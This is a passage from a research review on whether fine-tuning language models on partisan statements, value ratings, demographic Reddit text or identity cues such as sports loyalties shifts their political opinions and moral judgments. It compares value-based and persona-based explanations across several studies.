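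This design avoids the concern about style that applies to Chen and colleagues' study, because the model has no partisan prose to copy. The model could still infer what sort of person would agree with such a list.

The test used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. After training, the models' positions moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues in all five languages. The shift to the right was larger, since both models had started left of centre on most issues. Llama-3.1 showed one significant difference between languages, on expanding the welfare state, after right-leaning training, and Phi-3.5 showed none. With two models, two slants and eight issues, there were 32 comparisons, so one or two should be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

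Some of the non-English answers were less clear after training. In French, 98% of responses clearly expressed agreement or disagreement before training and 87% did afterwards, compared with 99% and 96% in English. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures cover all six stable models and the later ones cover only the trained copies. One possible cause Weeber and colleagues suggest is that the trained models sometimes answered in English.

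The models also wrote short opinionated texts on choices such as privatisation or public ownership, and a larger Llama model judged the texts. The left-slanted copies wrote the most left-leaning texts and the right-slanted copies the least left-leaning. Training on agreement therefore changed free writing too, but almost all the copies still leaned left.

The shifts were weaker when Weeber and colleagues selected training statements by a general left-right code instead of by the eight policy issues, probably because many of the statements concerned unrelated subjects. If the model had mainly learned which side to take, the subjects should have mattered less. But the shifts may also have been weaker because the general code distinguishes left from right less accurately.

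If partisan training changes a model's values, we would expect uniform shifts across languages, because the model would apply the same priorities in each one. Uniform shifts are harder to explain if the model adopts a persona tied to a national community. Conservatives in France and the United States differ on public health insurance, for instance, and a model that answered French questions as a typical French conservative should reflect that difference. But a persona that stays the same across languages, such as a generic English-speaking conservative who also knows French, would produce the same uniform shift as a change in values.

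Weeber and colleagues did not establish how the transfer works. English may dominate the models' internal representations, or training in any language might affect all the others equally. Training on German or Italian manifestos would help distinguish these explanations. The result may not extend far beyond the five related, well-documented languages studied. Weeber and colleagues cite earlier work by Choenni and colleagues, who fine-tuned multilingual models on other material and found that the models' cultural values changed differently across twelve test languages.

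### Distance from what?

Neither account really predicts that spillover should fade with semantic distance as such, because a value can bear on a remote subject and a typical speaker can have an opinion about one. Suppose a model learns from conversations that favour lower taxes. The following questions are both some way from taxes:

| Question | Limited-government principle | Typical conservative |
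|---|---|---|
| Should hairdressers need a state licence? | clear answer: no | no strong shared opinion |
| Do children today lack discipline? | no answer | often yes |

If the model's answers shifted only on the first question, that would favour the value account, and a shift only on the second would favour the persona account. If they shifted on neither, the simplest explanation would be that the model had learned some answers and extended them to similar questions, without learning a general value or persona. The decline the workshop researchers report fits this explanation at least as well as the other two, although the effect on the gender-bias task suggests that something more general also changed.

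The decline also seems inconsistent with Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5, where training on a different topic had nearly the full effect. The two findings could both hold if the effect weakens on questions less tied to party conflict. All six of Chen and colleagues' topics divide American parties, whereas questions about a broader worldview may divide them less sharply. This explanation would fit the persona account, or a single left-right factor, somewhat better than a set of separate values.

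*Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, a forum post about a NeurIPS 2025 paper, describes a prompting experiment that separated a user's values from writing style. The researchers gave models examples in which the user's preferred value always came with the same style, such as kindness with formality. They then offered choices in which kindness came in casual language. Nine models chose by value only 30% of the time and otherwise chose by style. The models chose correctly when told which option expressed which value, so they could recognise the values but did not infer that the user cared about them. Fine-tuning may work differently from learning from examples in a prompt.

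Paschalides and colleagues' bills would allow a similar test for politics. Each prompt gave a bill's text and its sponsor's party, so a model could do well by supporting its own side's bills without weighing their contents. Researchers could swap the party labels and leave the text unchanged. If a right-trained model still backed a deregulation bill under a Democrat's name, its vote would depend on the content, as the value account requires. If its vote changed with the label, it would be following the party, as one would expect if it were imitating a partisan.

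## Training on value statements

The partisan training data in the earlier experiments pairs every principle with a policy position, so either could cause a shift on other issues. Training a model on a value alone would be a cleaner test. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) come close in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They taught small models to rate one of Schwartz's ten values as unimportant, then tested how the models judged everyday disputes. They asked the models nothing about politics, so the study can show whether training on a value changes moral judgments elsewhere, but not whether it also changes political opinions.

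### Lowering one value at a time

Nie and colleagues used a language model to write 594 short first-person statements, each expressing one of the ten values in daily life. One statement for achievement is "I am always eager to set high standards and work diligently to meet them." They put the statements into about 16,000 survey questions with varied wording. Each question asked the model how much a statement motivates its actions, from 1 (hardly ever) to 6 (consistently), and the model could answer only with a number.

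The researchers first recorded how each original model rated statements about ten values. To lower the rating for security, for example, they changed the answer to 1 for every security statement and kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each value in each of three models, Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each training answer is a single digit, so it contains no arguments, policies or tone of voice. This removes most of the stylistic cues that complicate Chen and colleagues' results.

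On statements that were not in the training data, ratings of the value that training was meant to lower fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon, 2.39 in Llama and 2.57 in Qwen. Ratings of the other values changed by only 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points, respectively. The models had therefore learned something about the value itself, not just the training sentences. Hedonism was an exception, with ratings falling by at most 0.58 points and not falling in Falcon. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by only about 1 to 2 percentage points.

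Nie and colleagues also trained a control copy of each model on the same questions with all the original ratings, and compared every lowered copy with it. The survey format therefore can't explain a difference between the two. The control is imperfect because it learns answers the model already gives, so its weights should change little, while a lowered copy has to learn new answers. If learning new answers disturbs a model in some general way, the disturbance will appear only in the lowered copy.

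### Judging disputes on Reddit

The main test used posts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o chose the value most central to each post, then gave the verdicts it expected from someone strongly committed to that value and someone weakly committed to it. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a close friend a large sum. The central value is security, so a person who cares a lot about it would be expected to say the poster did nothing wrong, while a person who cares little about it would blame the poster. Two people checked 290 of these labels and mostly found them reasonable, with average ratings of 4.1 out of 5 for the choice of value and 4.4 for the verdicts.

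For each post, the models gave probabilities for three verdicts: at fault, not at fault and neutral. Nie and colleagues then calculated what they call Probability Gain:

gain = change in the weak-commitment verdict − change in the strong-commitment verdict + ½ × change in the remaining verdict

If the control gives these verdicts probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, and the lowered copy gives them 38%, 50% and 12%, the gain is 8 + 10 + 1 = 19 points. Probability that moves from one verdict to its opposite counts twice, so the average gain is roughly double the probability that moved.

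The average gains were 5.08 points for Falcon, 10.58 for Llama and 18.50 for Qwen. These averages exclude tradition, stimulation and hedonism, which each had 31 posts or fewer. The table still includes tradition because it is relevant to politics.

| Value lowered | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | +12.5 | +25.6 | +8.7 |
| Achievement | 95 | +13.7 | +19.2 | +39.6 |
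| Power | 243 | −0.9 | +7.4 | +5.4 |
| Security | 500 | +10.6 | +12.4 | +60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Tradition | 31 | −4.6 | −3.6 | −1.4 |
| Benevolence | 500 | +3.5 | +9.0 | +14.0 |
| Universalism | 500 | +3.6 | +8.2 | +14.6 |

Qwen's high average comes mostly from security. Without that value its average would be about 9.5, slightly below Llama's 10.2.

### Security, conformity and tradition

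Schwartz groups security, conformity and tradition as conservation values, which in people tend to go with conservative views on social questions. They did not behave as a group in these models. Lowering security changed the verdicts in the expected direction in all three models, but lowering conformity did so in none of them, even though the conformity ratings had fallen by 1.9 to 3.1 points. There were too few posts to tell what effect tradition had.

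The result for security needs some care as well. Nie and colleagues also trained copies to rate a value 6 instead of 1, which provides a pair of opposed training arms. The average effects of raising a value were −0.61, −3.61 and −2.11 points, where negative is the intended direction. They were probably small because the models already rated most values highly and had little room to go higher, much as Chen and colleagues' models had little room to move left. The results for security separate as follows:

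| Gain on security posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security lowered | +10.6 | +12.4 | +60.7 |
| Security raised | +2.1 | −2.8 | +2.5 |
| Common to both copies | +6.4 | +4.8 | +31.6 |
| Due to the direction of training | +4.3 | +7.6 | +29.1 |

Training Falcon and Qwen to care more about security moved their verdicts slightly in the same direction as training them to care less. The part of the shift common to both probably overstates how much training itself disturbed the verdicts, because the copies trained to care more had less to learn. Still, it would be unsafe to attribute all of Qwen's 60.7 points to a weaker concern for security.

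For instance, Qwen might have become quicker to blame people in general. In the loan example, the weak-commitment verdict is that the poster is at fault. If most of the security posts follow that pattern, a general tendency to blame would look like a loss of concern for security. Testing the same copy on posts about other values would show whether this happened, but Nie and colleagues report each copy's gains only on posts about its own value.

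### The wording of the statements

Nie and colleagues suspected that training on conformity failed because of the wording of its statements. About 75% of them contained words of restraint such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", compared with fewer than 19% of the statements for values outside the conservation group. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements to describe things a person actively does, without changing the value they expressed. After training on the new versions, the gain rose from −3.6 to +3.6 in Falcon, from −2.4 to +2.8 in Llama and from −3.0 to +2.0 in Qwen.

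They also did the reverse, rewriting the statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism in a more passive form, and every gain fell. Qwen's gain for universalism went from +14.6 to −11.8, so training it to rate universalism low now moved its verdicts towards those of someone who cares about it.

This result is hard to explain with the value account, because if training lowered a general priority, two ways of stating that priority should have similar effects. The rewriting may have changed the value, since a statement about organising people around a protocol can express achievement as much as conformity. Otherwise, the models learned something narrower than a value, perhaps a reluctance to endorse certain kinds of action. The persona account does not explain the result either, because a person who cares little about universalism is much the same person whichever set of statements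 they reject.

### Ratings compared with other methods

Nie and colleagues also tried lowering a value with DPO and with activation steering, using the same statements and the same amount of data. For DPO, a language model wrote an opposing version of each statement. They marked the opposing version as preferred for the target value and the original as preferred for every other value. The average gains were 1.13 points in Falcon, −3.59 in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity while it answers. They calculated this adjustment from the difference between the model's activity on opposing and on original statements. Two versions of activation steering gave average gains between −0.75 and 1.18.

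The weak DPO result counts somewhat against the persona account. The DPO copies learned from first-person prose by someone who rejects the value, which contains much more information about the speaker than a list of digits does. If the models had been imitating a speaker, the prose should have worked at least as well as the ratings. But the result may have a more ordinary explanation, such as unsuitable DPO settings or poor transfer from choosing between statements to answering questions. Weeber and colleagues did shift political positions with DPO, but they trained their models to prefer one answer to a question over another, which is closer to what the test required.

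A smaller experiment used text adventure games that reward points and record harmful acts. All three models scored fewer points when trained to value achievement less, which makes sense because the games' instructions ask the player to complete achievements and maximise points. Training them to value power less had mixed effects, and in Llama it increased both power-seeking and violations of ethical norms. Nie and colleagues conclude that the effects are easiest to interpret when the value and the task match closely. Most policy questions are further from statements about daily life than the Reddit disputes are, so any effect on politics might well be weaker.

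### Whether one value moves its neighbours

If a model's values followed Schwartz's circle, lowering security should also lower its neighbours, conformity and tradition, and raise values on the opposite side, such as self-direction. Training on one value could then shift several others, and plausibly the political positions associated with them. Nie and colleagues' experiment cannot show this, because they trained the models to keep the other nine values unchanged.

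Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, set out to measure such joint movement. They generated 264 everyday scenes from 12 countries, on topics such as work, religion, politics and national identity. For each scene and each of 56 specific values, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it. The tested model rated these actions on a five-point scale. Chen and Shen combined the ratings into a score for each of the ten broader Schwartz values in each scene, and calculated how far each score shifted after training.

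Their measure of coupling is the Spearman correlation between the shifts of two values across scenes. The invented example below uses four scenes:

| Shift in score | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Conformity | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Hedonism | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.25 |

Security and conformity rise and fall in the same order across the scenes, so their coupling is +1, although neither has changed on average. Hedonism has risen in every scene, but its coupling with the other two is 0. Coupling therefore differs from spillover as this report uses the term. High coupling means that two values shift in the same scenes, but an untrained value can change a lot even when its coupling is low.

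Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to strengthen the value "security" or to weaken "power", "stimulation" or "hedonism". The table gives averages over several points in training, and a positive gain means the value moved in the intended direction.

| Value trained | Method | Gain on that value | Overall coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, strengthened | SFT | −0.118 | 0.101 |
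| Security, strengthened | DPO | −0.148 | 0.121 |
| Power, weakened | SFT | −0.011 | 0.118 |
| Power, weakened | DPO | +0.093 | 0.135 |
| Stimulation, weakened | SFT | +0.253 | 0.110 |
| Stimulation, weakened | DPO | +0.081 | 0.111 |
| Hedonism, weakened | SFT | +0.069 | 0.122 |
| Hedonism, weakened | DPO | +0.091 | 0.121 |

Training to strengthen security weakened it under both methods. Putting a few examples in the prompt instead raised the same model's security score by 0.12 to 0.16. Supervised fine-tuning on power barely changed power, yet the overall coupling was about the same as when training on stimulation had a substantial effect. If training on one value caused others to change, one would expect more coupling when the trained value changed more.

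The coupling may be mostly noise. The test data amount to about 80 scenes, and two unrelated lists of 80 numbers typically have a rank correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative. Chen and Shen describe their overall figure as the average magnitude of coupling, and nearly all the figures in the table are close to 0.11. They report no chance baseline. The comparison is rough because the exact scaling of their figure is not entirely clear. The values with the most coupling also stayed largely the same when Chen and Shen changed a DPO setting, which is some evidence of real structure. But those runs all started from the same model's answers, which alone could make them look alike.

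Chen and Shen report that the values' joint movement follows Schwartz's circle, but their evidence comes from few-shot prompting, not training. The conservation values (conformity, tradition and security) sit together on the circle and were often among the values with the most coupling. More specifically, the circle predicts that neighbours should move together and opposites should move apart. Chen and Shen do not test this directly, and they note that strong links often joined distant values. They also do not list how far each untrained value moved after fine-tuning, or in which direction, so it is still unclear whether training on one conservation value shifts the others.

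### Value profiles learned from arguments

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of Llama-2 7B on each of 154 whole value profiles, instead of on single values. Each profile consists of importance ratings from 1 to 6 for all ten values. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with one value or one group of values rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey.

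The training method came from Kang and colleagues, who used it to test whether a model trained on a person's values could better predict that person's behaviour and opinions. The model is trained first to write arguments that fit a profile of values, then to rate its agreement with statements about values. The arguments came from a collection of about 8,000 texts for and against positions on social issues, each labelled with the values behind it. The fine-tuned copies of the model therefore learned positions on issues along with the values, so any difference in their political answers would be hard to attribute to the values.

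To measure harmful output, Choi and colleagues gave the models the openings of toxic sentences to complete. The value-trained copies produced toxic text 31% of the time on average, compared with 17% for the original model. Copying from the training data does not explain the increase, because an automatic toxicity detector scored only five of the training texts above 50% and none above 70%. The increase is hard to attribute to any one value because it is an average over very different profiles. It may come from learning to argue for opinions of any kind.

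Differences between the copies are more informative. Choi and colleagues tested how the weight a profile gave each value related to the model's answers to 25 categories of harmful request. Copies that gave more weight to hedonism, for instance, complied more often with requests for sexual content, and those that gave more weight to achievement produced less hate speech. The researchers matched several of these patterns to psychological research on people and concluded that a value-trained model is more likely to behave like a person with the same values. This conclusion is close to the persona account, since some of the human patterns they cite are statistical associations that don't follow from any principle. To explain the link between achievement and sexual content, for example, they cite a finding that students with poorer school results tend to become sexually active earlier.

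Other patterns fit neither account well. Copies that gave more weight to universalism, which includes tolerance and concern for all people, were more likely to help with deception. Copies that gave more weight to power produced more hate speech but were less likely to help with violence or deception. Choi and colleagues attribute the result for power to the training data, where many of the arguments labelled with power were for preventing violence. If so, the models were repeating positions from the data instead of working out what a desire for power implies. Ten values and 25 categories also give 250 relationships, so about a dozen would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

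One of the 25 categories, "political campaigning", also had a strong positive relationship with universalism. This category covers harmful requests connected with campaigns and does not measure whether a model leans left or right.

### Positions described as values

Some research measures political opinions directly and calls them values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's value on a topic as the share of its answers that support, oppose or stay neutral on it. By this definition, a model that usually supports immigration has a "pro-immigration value". In this report, that counts as a position, and a change in it does not show that any general priority has changed.

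Bhatia and colleagues tracked these positions while they turned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 into assistants. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during training, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary data changed the positions quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, mostly in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, that probability hardly changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that Alpaca alone moved their model to the left.

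Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on a standard dataset then had less effect, and they describe the changes as minimal. That description seems too strong for SimPO, a variant of DPO and one of the three methods they tried, which raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the generally weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually express nearly the same position. When they built pairs that did differ in position, preference training could change the models' positions, by an amount that depended on the method. Their explanation does not apply to the weak DPO results in Nie and colleagues' study, which deliberately paired opposite statements.

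### Testing value ratings on political questions

The models Nie and colleagues trained would suit a political test better than the others here, because a rating of 1 contains no political position. Strict border checks and gun licences would be good issues to test, because someone who cares most about safety might support both, while a typical American conservative supports border checks and opposes gun licences. If lowering the security value weakened a model's concern for safety, its support for both policies should fall. If the training instead led the model to imitate a liberal, it should support border checks less and gun licences more.

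The researchers would first have to remove any security statements that mention crime or national defence, since those would bring policy back into the training data. They would also need a better control than a copy trained on the model's original ratings. A copy with stimulation lowered would work well, because stimulation ratings fell by more than 2 points in all three models and the value has no obvious bearing on border checks or gun licences. If this copy's political answers changed as much as those of the copy with security lowered, the cause would be the training in general and not the lower rating for security. None of the four studies makes this comparison.

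## Training on text from demographic groups

Nie and colleagues reduced their training answers to single digits so that the answers would convey a value without a speaker's voice. Text by real members of a demographic group, by contrast, contains the group's values, opinions, tastes and turns of phrase, so a model trained on it can learn to imitate a speaker. It is hard to tell whether the model has acquired the group's outlook or only some of its answers.

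### Eleven groups from Reddit

*OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) describes a system that can answer a question as, for example, a German, a teenager or a conservative might. It uses eleven LoRA adapters for Llama-2-13B, one for each of two sexes, three age groups, four regions and two political sides. The researchers first trained a single smaller model with a different prompt for each group, but the groups' answers seemed to overlap less when each group had its own adapter.

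The text came from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman and AskWomen, where anyone can ask a question but only members of the named group should answer. The researchers found 91 such forums and chose 13. They used the title of each post as the question and the most upvoted replies as answers, and dropped anything longer than 75 words. They also removed comments by users who had posted in more than one related forum, such as both AskALiberal and AskConservatives. This left 11,000 to 20,000 question-answer pairs for each group.

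On these forums, people presumably ask Germans about life in Germany and women about relationships, so the adapters learn from different subjects as well as different speakers. Some of the text also states political opinions outright. If the conservative adapter opposes gun control, it may have learned that position directly from the text rather than through spillover, because conservatives on Reddit have surely discussed gun control at length. Selecting the most upvoted replies also favours opinions that are popular in the forum. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their "Americans" are Americans who post on one particular forum.

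In one sample answer, about stricter gun laws, the women's adapter wrote as an Australian with children, which looks very much like imitation. A concern for safety does not imply a nationality, so the answer fits the persona account better than the value account, although the adapter may have repeated something close to a training example. Haller and colleagues treat the answer as a sign that the groups overlap, since every woman on Reddit also has a country, an age and a political outlook.

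Their evaluation doesn't show how far this goes. Much of it consists of single answers to sample questions, and the summary of those answers contains errors. For instance, it lists the teenage and old-people adapters as opposing stricter gun laws, but both adapters' full answers support such laws. The researchers also had the adapters finish Wikipedia sentences from their openings. The liberal adapter's completions about liberalism were negative 26% of the time, compared with 16% for the conservative adapter. We wouldn't expect this under either account, but the argumentative tone of a political forum may explain it.

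### What averages leave out

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested a later version of the adapters, built on Microsoft's small model Phi-3 mini, against the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion, ethics and trust. They compared three conditions:

- the original model, with no group specified
- the original model, with a prompt telling it to answer as a member of the group
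- the adapters, with no description of the group in the prompt

Any difference between the adapters and the original model therefore came from training. The test covered ten of the eleven groups, leaving out teenagers because the survey covers only adults. The researchers used 193 questions and sampled 500 answers to each.

Researchers usually compare a model with a group one question at a time. A model can do well on this comparison without having anything like the group's ideology. In the invented example below, four real people and four simulated respondents answer two questions.

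| Respondent | People: lower taxes? | People: fewer gun laws? | Model: lower taxes? | Model: fewer gun laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |

On each question, 50% of the people's answers and 50% of the model's are in favour. But the people's answers show constraint, because a person's answer on taxes perfectly predicts their answer on guns (a correlation of +1). In the model, the two answers are uncorrelated (a correlation of 0). Matching the correlations is therefore better evidence of a shared ideology than matching the averages.

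### The adapters on the World Values Survey

Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers to each question and correlated these averages across the ten groups. They could not correlate answers across individual respondents because they sampled every answer separately, so no simulated respondent answered two questions. For example, if groups that attach more importance to religion tend to trust strangers less, those two questions are negatively correlated. The researchers then checked how closely the models' whole set of correlations resembled the one in the human data.

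| | Persona prompts | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from human answers, question by question (0 is best) | 0.219 | 0.198 |
| Similarity to human correlations between questions (1 is best) | 0.158 | 0.090 |
| Similarity to human correlations between topics (1 is best) | 0.240 | −0.018 |

The adapters came closer than the persona prompts to the human answers for eight of the ten groups. Their correlations between questions were also slightly closer to the human ones in size, but matched the human pattern less accurately. Neither method did well on the correlation measures, on which randomly shuffled data would score about 0 and two halves of the real survey sample agree at 0.997 or better.

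This is some evidence that the adapters learned separate answers rather than each group's outlook. If training had given each adapter a few general priorities, or taught it to imitate a typical member of its group, many of its answers should have shifted together, in roughly the way people's answers vary together. Williams and colleagues found a weaker match than either should have produced.

However, the evidence is weaker than it may look. The correlations are calculated from the group averages, so adapters that got every average right would also get every correlation right. Small errors in the averages can also reverse a correlation. For example, three groups might support each of two policies at rates of 45%, 50% and 55%. If the adapters give 52%, 50% and 48% for one policy and the correct figures for the other, the correlation changes from +1 to −1, although no figure is off by more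 than 7 points. The low scores mainly show that the adapters reproduced the differences between groups poorly. They do not show whether the conservative adapter has a coherent ideology on its own.

Williams and colleagues suggest that it would be better to have the model complete a whole questionnaire with its earlier answers in view. That would produce simulated respondents whose answers researchers could correlate, as in the table of taxes and guns. Real respondents also belong to several groups at once. To allow for this, *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) trains separate adapters for different demographic attributes on survey answers, then combines the ones that match a respondent's profile.

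### Closer answers or more random ones

Even the adapters' better score on separate questions may have little to do with the groups. People disagree, so their answers are spread over the options, while language models tend to repeat one answer. With persona prompts, the "liberal" version of Phi-3 answered each of 17 questions the same way every time the researchers asked it. So anything that makes a model's answers more varied is likely to bring them closer to the human ones.

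Williams and colleagues repeated the test at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced the adapters' average distance from the human answers from 0.223 to 0.192. This improvement is larger than the adapters' advantage over persona prompts, even though changing the temperature gives the model no information about any group.

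Some results also suggest that training disturbed the model. The liberal adapter gave unusable answers 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the liberal persona prompt. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the adapters' average answers by 0.13 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persona prompts had a similar problem, so much of this effect probably comes from Phi-3 itself. The researchers reversed the order for half of the samples, which balances the averages but makes the answers look more varied.

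Williams and colleagues report how well each adapter matches its own group. This doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from Reddit text in general, which they could measure by training an adapter on Reddit replies from no particular group. It also doesn't show whether the German adapter matches Germans better than the Latin American adapter does, which they could check by testing each adapter against every group.

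### Ratings from different groups

Some of these problems disappear if different groups judge the same text instead of writing their own. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a language model's answers to gender-related prompts. They then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models on ratings from liberals and conservatives, women and men, and White and Black participants. Within each pair of groups, the two training sets were the same size and covered the same kind of material, so the comparison is between models trained on different groups' ratings.

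Models trained on different groups' ratings differed slightly. Those trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored 0.049 higher on that quality than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and those trained on women's ratings of toxicity scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. For comparison, training on toxicity ratings from all participants reduced toxicity by about 0.24.

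The differences between groups did not carry over from the quality a model was trained on to other qualities. For example, models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity from models trained on conservatives' ratings. The two qualities are related, since training on all participants' ratings of emotional awareness reduced toxicity by about 0.15, but any effect of the raters' politics on toxicity was too small to detect.

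Ali and colleagues did not measure the models' political opinions. If a model had inferred from the ratings that the raters were liberal or conservative, it would probably have changed in other ways too. But the ratings may contain very little information about the raters. Conservatives rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, so a model could learn a more lenient standard from their ratings without learning anything about conservatives.

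An experiment at Stanford did measure opinions. It tested whether a model trained on people's preferences in neutral conversations also picks up their country's views on unrelated subjects, which the researchers call subliminal preference transfer. The only account used here is an unreviewed forum post that the forum's automatic filter rejected under a rule against text written largely with language models, so the figures need some caution.

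The researchers used a public collection of conversations in which people scored language models' replies. They kept only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial topics. For each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), they took about 600 pairs of replies and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to prefer the higher-scored reply in each pair. They then compared the four copies' answers to international survey questions with public opinion in each country.

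They found no reliable transfer. All four copies matched American and British opinion best, with a similarity of about 0.74 out of 1, and matched Chilean and Mexican opinion less well, at 0.70 to 0.72. The British copy even matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean copy did. The American and British copies differed slightly in punctuation, but a classifier could identify which one had written a text only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

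This result is weak evidence about training on a group's own words. The Chilean participants only scored replies written by language models, so the training data contained no Chilean writing to imitate. A larger model or more data might also have shown an effect.

### Answers on request

A model can learn what a group thinks without its default answers changing. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four models on SubPOP, a dataset that includes 3,229 training questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, the data gives the share of people choosing each answer in 22 American groups, defined by characteristics such as region, education and party. Every training prompt names the group. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions:

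mismatch = sum over all answers of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is the share of the group that chose an answer and q is the probability the model gives it. If 60% of Southerners choose "yes" on a yes-or-no question, the mismatch is 0.02 when the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, but 0.75 when it gives 10%. This measure therefore penalises the model heavily for treating a common opinion as rare.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 Pew survey questions on topics absent from the training data. The average distance between predicted and real answers fell from 0.173 to 0.106 in Llama-2-7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 in Llama-3-70B. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.178, so the smaller model was barely better than guessing before training. The gains were similar on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and on groups absent from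 the training data, such as particular age groups.

To test whether the models had improved only by learning what Americans in general think, Suh and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B's predictions for six levels of education. Among real people, opinions differ more between groups that are further apart in education. The trained model reproduced this pattern, although its training data had included only two of the six levels. The original model had not reproduced it, so training had taught the model to use the education label in the prompt.

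This is a different kind of spillover to new topics from the one Chen and colleagues found. The same trained model can predict liberal answers for one prompt and conservative answers for the next, so it has become better at imitating whichever speaker the prompt names rather than acquiring one group's values. Every prompt in Suh and colleagues' main tests names a group, so the tests don't show whether the model's answers also changed when the prompt names nobody.

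*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) hints that such changes may be limited. The researchers trained a model on survey questions about one topic at a time, and its answers on other topics nearly always moved closer to the human ones too. But its answers to free-form questions showed no discernible difference from the original model's. The researchers had expected this because the training only taught the model to choose answer letters.

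Training on fixed choices did change free writing in Weeber and colleagues' experiment with party manifestos. This may be because every example in their data favoured the same political side, whereas a model trained on survey data learns to reproduce disagreement.

### Self-descriptions without opinions

The most direct test of the persona account would be to train a model on bare self-descriptions, such as "I am a 60-year-old woman from Ohio", and measure its politics. No published study appears to have done this. Terry's work on sports loyalties comes closest, but it used an identity cue, not a description of the speaker.

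Survey-based training sometimes includes sentences like this, but only in the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), each survey question follows a first-person description of the group, and the model has to reply with one letter. The training applies only to that letter, so the model learns how to answer after reading a self-description, not to describe itself that way. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar setup and trains the model to give the group's most common answer.

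Persona descriptions in a prompt can affect a model's political answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven models 200,000 invented persona descriptions and found shifts on the Political Compass Test, which were generally larger in larger models. Because the personas were in the prompt, this does not show whether training on the same descriptions would affect answers to prompts that don't mention them.

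Researchers could train one copy of a model to describe itself as an older woman from Ohio and another as a young man from California, with no opinions in either dataset, and then ask both copies political questions without mentioning any identity. The persona account predicts that each copy will move toward the typical opinions of its persona's demographic group. The value account gives no reason to expect a difference, because the training data contains no priorities. If neither copy moved, the researchers would still need to check whether the training had created a persona at all, for instance by asking about music or childhood memories. A model that had only memorised an age and a home state would answer those questions as it did before training.

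## Identity cues without political content

Researchers have trained models on several other hints about who is speaking, including sports loyalties, a famous politician's prose style, a historical period and claims not to be an AI. Some of these hints moved the models' political answers in a consistent direction, but sports loyalties did not.

### Favourite sports teams

Every example in Terry's training data paired the question "What's your favorite sports team?" with an answer that was only a team's name. One copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 99 teams from the American South, and the other on 98 from coastal states. The lists included all available professional teams and the better-known college teams, with Clemson University's football, basketball and baseball teams as three separate answers. No example stated a political opinion. Each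 copy trained on its full list four times.

Terry tested the prediction that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. The test used nine questions fixed in advance, each answered with a single digit from 0 to 9. Eight questions covered how much the model supported gay marriage, abortion, immigration, the Second Amendment, spending on social welfare, the immigration enforcement agency ICE and each of the two main parties. The other covered how big a problem it considered climate change. For each question, Terry took the probabilities of the model's five most likely answers and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

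The original model gave one digit a probability above 95% on eight of the nine questions. Both trained copies were much less certain, and they resembled each other more than they resembled the original. On gay marriage, where the original almost always answered 9, both copies sometimes answered 1, which is a conservative shift. On ICE, where the original answered 5, both often answered 0, which is a liberal shift. Both copies also supported the Second Amendment more than the original did, and they supported abortion too.

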